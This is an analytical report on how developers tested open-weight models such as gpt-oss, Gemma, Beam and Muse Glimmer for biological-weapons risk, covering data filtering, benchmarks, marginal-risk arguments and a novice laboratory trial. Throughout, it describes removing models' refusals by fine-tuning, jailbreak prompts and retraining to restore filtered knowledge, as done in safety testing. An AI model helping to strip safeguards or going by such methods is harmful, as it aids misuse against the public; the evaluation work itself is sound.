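In *Deep Ignorance*, published the same month, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported far better results from filtering. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents about potentially dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pre-training documents. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

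The researchers had to modify WMDP to measure what the models knew about biology. Someone who always picks the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions, far above the 25% expected from blind guessing. A correction that assumes blind guessing can therefore overstate what a model knows. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer separately, so it could not compare them. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on that version.

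The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning attacks. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, and the models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pre-training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid one of those added safeguards but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge.

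Filtering worked well for O'Brien and colleagues, while halving the data made no visible difference to gpt-oss. A likely reason is that the same facts appear in many documents. If a fact appears in a thousand documents and a developer removes half of them, the model can still learn it from the other 500. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove them all. Their models were also small and fairly weak, whereas gpt-oss-120b is about 17 times as large and may learn more from a few mentions.

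Search may also explain part of the difference. OpenAI let both gpt-oss and o4-mini browse the web when they answered its long-form questions, so either model could have looked up facts missing from its training. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could likewise use biological information that the researchers supplied in the prompt. None of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. The researchers add that a model may offer limited uplift in such cases, since a person could use the search tool without it.

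The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* also used little compute, about 17 hours each on two chips, or 34 chip-hours. At the price assumed above, OpenAI's imagined attacker could afford roughly 15,000 times as many chip-hours. Filtering therefore looks like a good defence against an attacker with little money, but neither study tested whether a rich one could restore the missing knowledge with a long new round of pre-training.

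### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied hacking by AI agents, to review its fine-tuning method. They read an early draft and unpublished details of the data, and questioned OpenAI's researchers for an hour. The first results METR saw were from OpenAI's earlier trial of the method on o4-mini.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them urgent. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22, including 9 of the urgent ones. It added training data on protocol debugging, built TroubleshootingBench, updated its virology test and reported refusals separately from other failures.

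OpenAI turned down three urgent requests. One was to drop ProtocolQA, and another was to let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best. OpenAI had done this for some of the hacking tests and expected little benefit from doing it for all tests.

The remaining request concerned an attacker who might put most questions to a stronger closed model and use gpt-oss only for those the closed model refused. OpenAI replied that closed models seldom refuse its harmless proxy questions, so a calculation based on them would reveal little about real malicious tasks. That is a fair point about the questions, but it leaves this use of gpt-oss unmeasured.

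METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine of them, while METR recorded eight as implemented and one, an urgent request for clear criteria for High capability, as only partly met.

The review was narrow by design. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, and METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. Because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential, it also had METR delete a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, so outsiders can't fully trace what the review changed.

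METR was not asked about people with more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights. The start-up might intend no harm, but its model could be more dangerous than anything OpenAI tested. A developer could discover some such uses through a staged release, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes as a way to watch how people use a model before making the weights public.

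### Llama 3 and Gemma without such a test

OpenAI criticized earlier open-weight releases, citing Llama 3 and the first Gemma report, for estimating harm from how often the released model refused unsafe requests. This is unfair to Meta, which also measured the attack plans that people wrote. But OpenAI was right that these developers had tested the released versions. The chemical and biological sections of the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 reports describe no adversarial fine-tuning. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* also notes that Meta's attempts to provoke harmful behaviour before releasing Llama 3 were not reported to involve altering the model.

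| Model | Refusals removed? | Further training for the test? | Search or documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, both |
| Gemma 2 and 3 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | Yes | Web browsing |

Meta's finding of "no significant uplift" applies to Llama 3 as Meta tested it, with a web search tool and a library of papers. Adding such tools is one way to strengthen a downloaded copy, so the test covered that. But if the model refused some of the teams' requests, a copy that didn't refuse might have helped them more.

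Others have since retrained Llama models, including one with 8 billion parameters that became one of the "uncensored" models OpenAI cites. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, and someone else then removed its refusals. It is much smaller than the models in Meta's trial, so it doesn't contradict Meta's result, but it shows how much a downloaded model can differ from the one its developer tested.

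Google does not say whether the Gemma models scored low because they had never learned the material or because they refused to give some answers they knew. Removing the refusals would expose those answers, but *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a small amount of fine-tuning would not easily teach the models material they had never learned.

OpenAI's further training of gpt-oss produced modest gains, but Llama 3 and Gemma 2 may have had more room to improve. Those older models came out before developers commonly gave open models the kind of intensive reasoning training that gpt-oss had already received.

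In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues at RAND (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They proposed four practices, which they call proportional evaluation, to cover risks that tests designed for closed models leave out. Only one family met all four, and most met none. These results describe how well developers tested their models and do not show that the other 36 families are dangerous.

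RAND researchers later studied several open-weight models and found that removing the safeguards was easy and cheap. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) records no tamper-resistant safeguards on the weights that Meta and several other companies had released. A developer should therefore at least test a copy without refusals. Meta would have needed new participants for another trial, but Google could have asked an altered copy of Gemma the same closed questions.

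## "Does not significantly advance" the frontier: comparison with other open models

OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would "significantly advance the frontier of biological capabilities in open foundation models", and answered no. This claim is about marginal risk and is separate from the finding that the model was below High. If ten downloadable models could each guide a beginner through an attack, an eleventh that did it equally well would be dangerous without advancing the frontier.

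According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI gave the comparison with other open models more weight than in its earlier releases because it has no meaningful way to intervene once the weights are public. That inability to intervene is also a reason to worry more about how dangerous the model is in itself, regardless of what other models people can download.

### The three rivals

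OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek's reasoning model. During the tests, two other Chinese companies released strong open models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking, and OpenAI added both to the comparison. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) credits them with raising open models to a level that gpt-oss did not significantly exceed. The conclusion therefore depended partly on timing, and might have been different if OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, when the other open models were weaker.

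On OpenAI's long-form questions about biological threats, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored within noise of all three other open models. It was comparable to Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly better than R1 on ProtocolQA. On TroubleshootingBench, both the fine-tuned and the original gpt-oss outperformed the other open models by a statistically significant margin.

This exception matters because OpenAI's case that gpt-oss was below High relied on the model's weakness at troubleshooting. On 52 questions, a gap usually has to be fairly wide to be statistically significant. Gpt-oss scored highest, though all the models were still below the experts' threshold. But OpenAI's claim was about open models, and on this skill gpt-oss did advance what open models could do.

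SecureBio, an outside group, compared the models on four sets of questions covering virology, human pathogens, molecular biology and advanced research problems. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points above R1 with browsing, and about the same as o3. The altered gpt-oss also did better than an unaltered R1 in SecureBio's wider assessment, which included DNA-design tasks for AI agents. OpenAI cautions that the browsing setup used for R1 made this result somewhat uncertain.

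SecureBio finished its external analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, so its results do not cover the two models that mattered most to OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with those models itself.

### Unequal conditions

In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss could browse the web, and one version had extra training in biology. The three rival models had neither advantage. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, but for the rivals it relied on jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a model's refusals.

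These differences favour gpt-oss, and OpenAI argues that they make its comparison conservative. A rival that matches gpt-oss without browsing or extra training would probably do better with them. Suppose the altered gpt-oss scores 60% with browsing and a rival scores 58% without it (invented figures). If browsing would add 5 points to the rival's score, the rival would be 3 points ahead when both models can browse.

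That reasoning works well where a rival came close to gpt-oss, but where gpt-oss was ahead, readers can't tell how much of its lead came from its advantages in the test. Browsing probably explains little of the lead on TroubleshootingBench, because the procedures were not online. Extra training can't explain why the original model, which didn't have it, also led.

OpenAI tried to estimate how much browsing would help a rival model by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a search product that OpenAI believed ran on R1. It also compared the released gpt-oss, without browsing, with the unaltered rivals. On most tests, it found that another open model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss.

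The match on the long-form questions means very little, because the released gpt-oss refused to answer them and almost any rival that answered would have beaten it. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss was ahead. So of the four tests OpenAI ran itself for the companion paper, only the tacit knowledge and ProtocolQA tests usefully support the claim about the released model.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* acknowledges that OpenAI was underestimating the rival open models' "true worst-case capabilities". Correcting for this would make gpt-oss a smaller advance over those models, but it would also mean that the open models already in circulation are more capable, and therefore more dangerous, than their scores suggest.

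### "No" or "a small amount"

OpenAI explains its "no" in the model card's introduction by saying that, on most tests, existing open models as released nearly match the *fine-tuned* gpt-oss. The companion paper is more cautious. It describes the fine-tuned model as generally the most capable open-weight model, and makes the "at or near" claim only about the released one. It concludes that the release "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities".

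The two conclusions are compatible, because a small contribution need not be a significant advance. But the card's introduction does not mention that OpenAI's researchers thought the release might make a small contribution.

OpenAI seems to have used "significantly" to mean by enough to matter. It was not using the statistical sense that Meta used for Llama 3, by which gpt-oss did significantly advance open models on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI does not say how large an advance would matter, so an outsider can't tell what result would have changed its conclusion.

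### Testing the argument

The argument from marginal risk is that people can already download a capable model, so if a new model is about as capable, an attacker who couldn't get it would use the old one and do about as well. Publishing the new model therefore adds little risk, and withholding it would mean giving up benefits that can be substantial. For example, gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3 on a test of health conversations, and OpenAI expects open models to be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost can be obstacles.

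The strongest part of the argument is its premise that rival models' weights are already available. Anyone can check this, and a rival's developer can't withdraw the copies people already have.

The claim that the new model is only "about as capable" is harder to establish. OpenAI judged this by test scores, and acknowledged that models might also differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune and how often they make things up. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, while the three models it was compared with are all bigger. More people can run a model that needs less hardware, even if its scores are no higher.

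The argument also doesn't account for attackers who use several models. OpenAI found that no open model was consistently the best, which suggests that the models have different strengths. Suppose an old model and a new one each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, and 40 of those are the same questions. Someone with both has access to 60 correct answers, so the new model adds 10 without beating the old one's score. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the user has to work out which model is right when they disagree.

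The argument also assumes that a small gain in ability causes only a small increase in harm. This is reasonable if each improvement helps people a little, but less so if a beginner already has almost everything needed and the new model supplies the rest.

A developer can make this argument even if the existing models are dangerous. In July 2025, shortly before the gpt-oss release, Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risk, a warning level between green and red. Matching a model in that zone would be weak evidence of safety.

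### Small steps that add up

Suppose the best open model scores 40% on some test, and five developers then release models in turn, each scoring 4 points higher than the last. Each gain is about the size of gpt-oss's lead over R1 in SecureBio's tests, and each developer can reasonably say that its model did not significantly advance the state of the art. Together, though, the five models raise the best score from 40% to 60%.

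If models became dangerous at 55%, the fourth release would reach that level with an increase no larger than the others, so comparing it with the previous release would not reveal the danger. Comparing every model with the original 40% would show the growing gap, and a fixed limit at 55% would stop the fourth release.

OpenAI's researchers warn that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could push open models to High or Critical levels "even without any clear step change improvements".

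OpenAI did apply a fixed limit to gpt-oss by judging separately that it was below High, so the cumulative problem doesn't show that the release was a mistake. But the comparison with other open models can't make up for weaknesses in that judgment. If the judgment was wrong, matching Kimi K2 would mean only that Kimi K2 was probably close to High too.

Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking would have improved the choice of open models even if OpenAI had never published gpt-oss, so a defender of marginal risk could rightly argue that restraint by one company changes little. But all five developers in the example could make the same argument, and the score would still rise by 20 points.

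### Code World Model, Beam and Muse Glimmer

Other developers soon included gpt-oss in their own baselines.

| Model | Developer's verdict | Comparison behind it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, 2025) | Does not significantly advance the state of the art | R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Thinking |
| Code World Model (Meta, 2026) | "At or below" similar open models | gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Coder, Llama 4 Maverick |
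| Beam (Reflection, 2026) | Marginal contribution "immaterial" | 12 other open models, including gpt-oss-120b |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta, 2026) | Chemical and biological risk no higher than moderate | Meta's own risk levels |

#### Code World Model

In *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta concluded that its coding model was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe because it consistently performed at or below the level of three other open models. Code World Model roughly matched experts on two biology tests, scoring 31.2% on SecureBio's human-pathogen test, where the expert baseline was 31%, and 23.8% on the virology test, where experts scored 22%. But all three other models scored higher on both tests, with gpt-oss the highest at 48.1% and 40.7%.

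"At or below" is a stricter standard than OpenAI's "does not significantly advance", because a model that meets it can't raise the best available score. But it becomes easier to meet each time another company publishes a stronger model. On BioLP-Bench, for example, Meta's Code World Model beat Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick at finding mistakes in biology protocols, and it would have come first if the comparison had not included gpt-oss.

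Meta did no adversarial fine-tuning, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This assumption leaves out an expert who fine-tunes the model and publishes the result for others. Meta said it intended to explore adversarial fine-tuning in future.

Meta also said its results put Code World Model within the "moderate" risk level of its Frontier AI Framework. The framework defines that level by uplift, but Meta compared models with one another. Scoring below gpt-oss does not show how much either model would help a person who otherwise had only the internet.

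#### Beam

Reflection made marginal risk its formal standard. It rates a model "Limited" if the model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability as "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", so Reflection rated Beam Limited.

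The question sets mostly support the comparison. Beam led narrowly on human pathogens, but it tied for third of 13 models on virology with 52%, and came eighth on both molecular biology and advanced research problems.

Beam was weaker on two multi-step DNA-design tasks for AI agents, ranking eleventh on each by average score. On the harder task, it averaged 27.9%, but its best of three attempts at each target averaged 51.6%, which ranked fifth. An attacker can also try several times, though a beginner might not recognize the best attempt.

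Reflection also ran a human trial comparing Beam with Kimi K3, a newer open model from Moonshot AI. It assigned ten people without scientific backgrounds to each model and gave them five hours to plan how to produce a dangerous virus, using only that model. A specialist marked the plans against a rubric. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3.

Nearly all the difference came from one Kimi K3 user, who scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average falls to about 1.1. Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. Reflection acknowledged that the trial was too small to show a statistically significant difference, but concluded that neither model offered material uplift to novices.

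The trial can't establish that. It had no internet-only group, so it could compare the two models but not measure uplift from either. Ten people are also too few to detect rare successes. If one beginner in ten could write a high-scoring plan with Beam, the chance of finding no such person in a group of ten would be:

*0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, or 35%*

Rare successes matter in biosecurity because one capable attacker could do enormous harm even if most people failed. The score of 56 is therefore more informative about this risk than the median of zero.

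The trial does fit the narrower question of marginal risk, since it compares Beam with a model that anyone could already download. It found no evidence that Beam is more dangerous than Kimi K3. But if Kimi K3 did help the person who scored 56, that comparison is not very reassuring.

#### Muse Glimmer

Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* reports that Meta also plans to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. In the model card on its *Muse Glimmer 30B* page, Meta rates the model's chemical and biological risk as no higher than moderate. This rating uses Meta's own risk levels, although Meta had supported the same rating for Code World Model by comparing that model with other open models.

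Reflection's tests provide some outside evidence about Muse Glimmer. The model refused 77.1% of high-risk biology requests, the highest rate among the 13 models tested, though this rate applies only to the version Meta published. All 13 models had human-pathogen scores above the expert reference.

### Where open models stood in 2026

The best scores on SecureBio's tests have risen since gpt-oss, much as scores rose in the example of the five releases. Meta found that gpt-oss scored highest of four open models on all three tests below. Reflection later tested a newer group of models.

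| Test | Expert reference | gpt-oss-120b, tested by Meta | Best open model, tested by Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 47.4% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Human pathogens | 31% | 48.1% | 61.0% (Beam) |
| Virology, text only | 21–22% | 40.7% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |

The increases of 12 to 16 points are only approximate, because two companies ran the tests separately and Reflection used newer versions of the human-pathogen and virology questions. The molecular biology comparison is probably the most reliable, since both companies used a 200-question version. The 12-point rise on that test could have come from three model releases that each added 4 points.

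Open models now score well above the expert baselines on these tests, even though each expert answered questions matched to their own field and the models answered questions from all the fields.

SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only a few months behind two of the best closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web. OpenAI classifies GPT-5.5 as High in biology and chemistry.

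The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI rated its overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. By then, OpenAI had already treated the reasoning version of the original GPT-5 as High.

These findings make it unsafe to assume that the leading open models are still below High, but they don't prove that GLM-5.2 would meet OpenAI's definition of High. CAISI's comparison with GPT-5.2 covered overall ability rather than biology, and OpenAI's rating of GPT-5 was a precaution. A few months' difference could also matter near a threshold.

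Models that are close in ability can also differ in risk. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks, and SaferAI's Henry Papadatos told reporters that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". An open model slightly weaker than GPT-5.5 may be easier to misuse, because OpenAI can monitor how people use GPT-5.5 and block them.

A developer could now release a model that matched GLM-5.2 and truthfully report that it did not advance beyond existing open models. OpenAI might still consider a model with those abilities too dangerous to offer without safeguards.

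## Whether question scores predict help in a laboratory

The best open-weight models now beat specialists on several sets of biology questions. A developer can still argue that such a model is safe because, as Google reasoned, answering the questions is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. Whether this argument holds depends on how well a question score, high or low, predicts how much the model would help someone in a laboratory. In February 2026, researchers published the largest experiment on this so far.

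### Two public tests

WMDP-Bio, the 1,273-question biology part of WMDP, has the same design as the chemistry part and also leaves out the most sensitive material. It doesn't require a model to write a plan, look at a photograph or fix a failed experiment.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to laboratory work. The published version has 322 questions, while the one OpenAI used for the gpt-oss model card has 350. In TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, who co-wrote the test, describes a typical question. A researcher has grown a particular virus in a particular type of cell under stated conditions, reports what went wrong and asks for the most likely cause. Donoughe and his colleagues wanted questions that nobody could answer with a web search.

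According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, each question has 4 to 10 statements, and the person or model has to pick all the true ones. With five statements there are 32 possible selections, so a blind guess is right about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on WMDP-Bio.

VCT's writers excluded explicitly hazardous material. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the test as measuring practical knowledge rather than the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. Many questions depend on images, so Reflection, which tested models on text alone, had to drop 172 of the 279 questions in the version it describes.

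### Who scores what on VCT

TIME reported that in the April 2025 paper that introduced VCT, virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except colleagues and language models.

The 28% figure for novices comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026), in which novices averaged 27.7% with models and 5.1% with only the internet. That is a large gain, but the group that took the written tests had only ten people, from fields such as English and philosophy. Some of the study's participants also had experience evaluating or prompting language models, so they may have got more out of the models than most beginners would.

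Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives the highest figures, 55% to 61% for the latest models working alone, but doesn't name the models or the study. The range is plausible, since Reflection measured 56.4% for GLM-5.2 on the text-only questions.

These scores exaggerate the differences between the groups, because one misjudged statement makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose every question had six statements, and a person judged each one correctly with probability *a*, independently of the others. The expected score would be:

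*score = a⁶*

The last column of the table gives the value of *a* calculated from each score. These values are only a rough guide because real questions vary in length and mistakes on the same question tend to occur together.

| Who took the test | VCT score | Implied accuracy per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% | 61% |
| Virologists | 22.1% | 78% |
| Novices with models | 27.7% | 81% |
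| o3 alone (2025) | 43.8% | 87% |
| Latest models alone (2026) | 55–61% | 91–92% |

Under these assumptions, o3 scores twice as high as the virologists because it judges 87% of statements correctly, compared with their 78%. That is a real advantage, but it doesn't make o3 twice as good an adviser. The novices with only the internet scored little better than the 2% or so expected from tossing a coin for each statement.

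### How a score can mislead

#### Answers seen in training

A model may have met the questions before. Anyone can download WMDP, so its questions and answers can end up in the text that companies use to train models. Suppose a model has memorized 20% of a test's answers and would get 40% of the rest right unaided:

*score = 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.40) = 0.52*

The model scores 52% on a test where its real ability would earn it 40%. Some novices in the February 2026 study found questions from two public tests, Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. A company that gathers training text from the web can pick up the same pages.

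#### Scores at the ceiling

A test also stops being useful when most models do about equally well on it. In Meta's comparison, for example, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b scored about the same on WMDP-Bio, although gpt-oss-120b was clearly better at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

One of the laboratory trial's authors explains in a post for METR (2026) that companies could once help to rule out risk by showing that their models did worse than experts on a test. Companies can no longer make that argument once a model outscores the experts, even if it is still far from a perfect score.

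Leading models released before VCT came out could already outscore the average virologist on it. The June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, available a month before Llama 3.1, scored 26.9%, according to TIME. VCT could still have helped to rule out concern about a weak model, but not about the best ones available by then.

#### Questions that don't need the skill

People or models can sometimes answer a question without the skill it is supposed to test, for example by picking the longest option on WMDP-Bio. VCT's format makes such tricks harder, but a less obvious weakness is that an expert has already described the problem in the question.

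A baker might write that a sourdough loaf spread flat after eleven hours in a warm kitchen, and that the dough was slack and smelled of alcohol. Anyone who knows to mention these details has nearly worked out that the dough rose for too long. A beginner would write, "My bread is flat." A model might answer the baker perfectly and still be of little help to the beginner, who doesn't know which details matter and can't tell whether the reply makes sense.

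### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that tested whether AI models help people do biology work in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

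The participants worked alone, in up to 39 sessions of four hours, on five harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers gave the participants goals but no instructions, and they had to choose the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

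Four of the people who had models (5.2%) and five of those who had only the internet (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead.

The researchers had expected far more people to finish, about 40% with models and 19% without. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would mean a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. Meta's trial of Llama 3 may have had the same weakness, but Hong and colleagues published the numbers readers need to see it in theirs.

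Because the main comparison was imprecise, the researchers later fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks. It allows for differences between tasks and between people, and uses each task's results to inform the estimates for the others. For a typical task of this kind, it estimates that access to AI models multiplies the chance of success by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models therefore probably helped a little, but the interval also includes no effect, a slight hindrance and, near its upper end, a chance of success two and a half times as high. The estimate for completing all three core tasks was 1.32, so multiplying 1.42 by itself for each further task would be wrong.

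The results for partial progress also favour the model group. In the cell task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes this as a positive trend that falls short of statistical significance on the most demanding measure.

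On VCT, novices with models scored more than five times as high as novices without them. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn against comparing estimates of uplift from such different kinds of study. Still, the VCT and laboratory studies both gave people o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain why the benefit looked so much smaller in the laboratory.

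Part of the explanation may be how people used the models. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, and heavier users did no better at the cell task than lighter ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn skills such as sterile technique more easily from a demonstration than from text.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

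Many people took the result as proof that beginners are held back by a lack of tacit knowledge. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND then reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates on the DNA assembly task, which starts at a computer. Participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join and which method to use before doing any laboratory work. A model should be able to help with those choices even if it can't teach anyone to use a pipette.

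Sixty people in the model group requested materials for the task, and 56 of them requested the right ones, by the original study's count. Only 12 of the 56, or 21%, made the correct product, which seemed to show that practical skill was the main obstacle.

The notebooks, however, showed that many participants had requested several pieces of DNA that included the right ones, then used the wrong ones in the laboratory. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

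About half of the people who attempted the task had a plan that would have failed even if a skilled person had carried it out. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

The 41% success rate may overstate how well the others would have done with a workable plan. People who chose the right materials may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how the rest would have done. Practical skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. SecureBio also has an interest in the question, because it writes tests such as VCT, which would matter less if their scores had little to do with laboratory work.

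The finding changes what the trial implies about later models. A model that reasons better could help beginners if they fail because a model chose the wrong DNA, but it may not help much if they fail because they lack manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes the team found, and that the 2025 models did much worse with poorly written questions.

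### Agents that carry out tasks

Some newer tests give a model a job to finish. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) includes three tasks for AI agents, which are models that can run code and use software tools. The tasks are to design pieces of DNA for assembly, to write the program for a laboratory robot that joins DNA, and to complete a dual-use task about DNA suppliers' screening of orders. Software checks the finished work against fixed criteria, so the score doesn't depend on a grader's opinion.

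The researchers tested eight models ten times on each task. They also recruited specialists with doctorates or equivalent experience and gave them up to five hours per task. The specialists averaged 33%, 22% and 20% on the three tasks. Every model, including the open-weight models Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, beat the median specialist on all three. But the specialists had to write code as well as understand biology, and some of their errors were in the code, so their scores partly reflect their programming skill.

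Some models scored 100% on the DNA design and robot tasks, so these tasks leave little room to measure improvement. The models were weakest on the screening task, which has no published method to follow.

Liu and colleagues then tried the robot task in a laboratory with o4-mini, a model from the same period as those in the 2025 trial. The model wrote programs for three experiments using a harmless commercial kit, and all three assembled the DNA correctly. A person gave it the kit's instructions, photographs of the robot's deck and any error messages.

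The model did better in the laboratory than in simulation. The researchers think this is because it often didn't check its work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory the person kept giving it the error messages until the program ran. A score can therefore understate practical ability as well as overstate it, and how much feedback the model gets may matter more than whether the test is on a computer or in a laboratory.

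An agent also avoids one of the problems beginners had in the trial, since nobody has to understand its advice and copy it by hand. But somebody still has to own a robot, set it up and recognize a failure that produces no error message. The three tasks cover only part of the work. They make it more believable that newer models would avoid the planning mistakes of 2025, but they don't show that a beginner could finish the sequence that almost nobody in the trial completed.

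### Two readings of the trial

The trial can be read as showing that question scores overstate practical help, and so that developers who drew reassuring conclusions were right. Participants had access to models that beat virologists on VCT, but the models helped them at most a little. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the model group would finish the core tasks, about five times the actual share. Torres thinks the results should temper concern about people with no scientific background.

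This reading works best for the older open-weight models. Even after OpenAI's fine-tuning, gpt-oss generally did no better than o3, which the trial's participants could use freely. If o3 and competing models gave beginners so little help, gpt-oss probably wouldn't have given them much more. Llama 3 and the early Gemma models were weaker than gpt-oss. The trial therefore provides some of the evidence about beginners that OpenAI's tests lacked.

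The other reading is that the trial cannot rule out that later models would help in a laboratory, because it was too small, tested models that are now out of date and included only novices. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, for example, came out ten months after the trial ended. Hong and colleagues themselves caution against using their results to estimate worst-case risk. Active Site plans to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026.

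Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology could gain more from a model's help than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's models helped specialists with doctorates work faster and write better protocols for complex virology experiments than specialists with only the internet. Even so, all the protocols written with the models contained an error that would have made the experiment fail.

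The first reading is more convincing for beginners using mid-2025 models, and the second for newer models or better-trained users. In 2025, a high score was a poor guide to how much a beginner would achieve in the laboratory, but part of the shortfall came from bad advice, which better models can correct.

The trial provides less evidence about low scores. Everyone in the model group could choose among several of the best models available, so the trial covered only one level of ability. To learn whether low-scoring models give less help, researchers would have to give similar groups weaker and stronger models and compare the results. METR's post says that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. It puts the cost of the 2025 trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench.

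The post recommends running such trials about every six months to check whether the quicker question sets still predict help in a laboratory. It limits the proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse. The developer of an open-weight model would need the result before publishing the weights, and the 2025 trial took a team of four more than a year.
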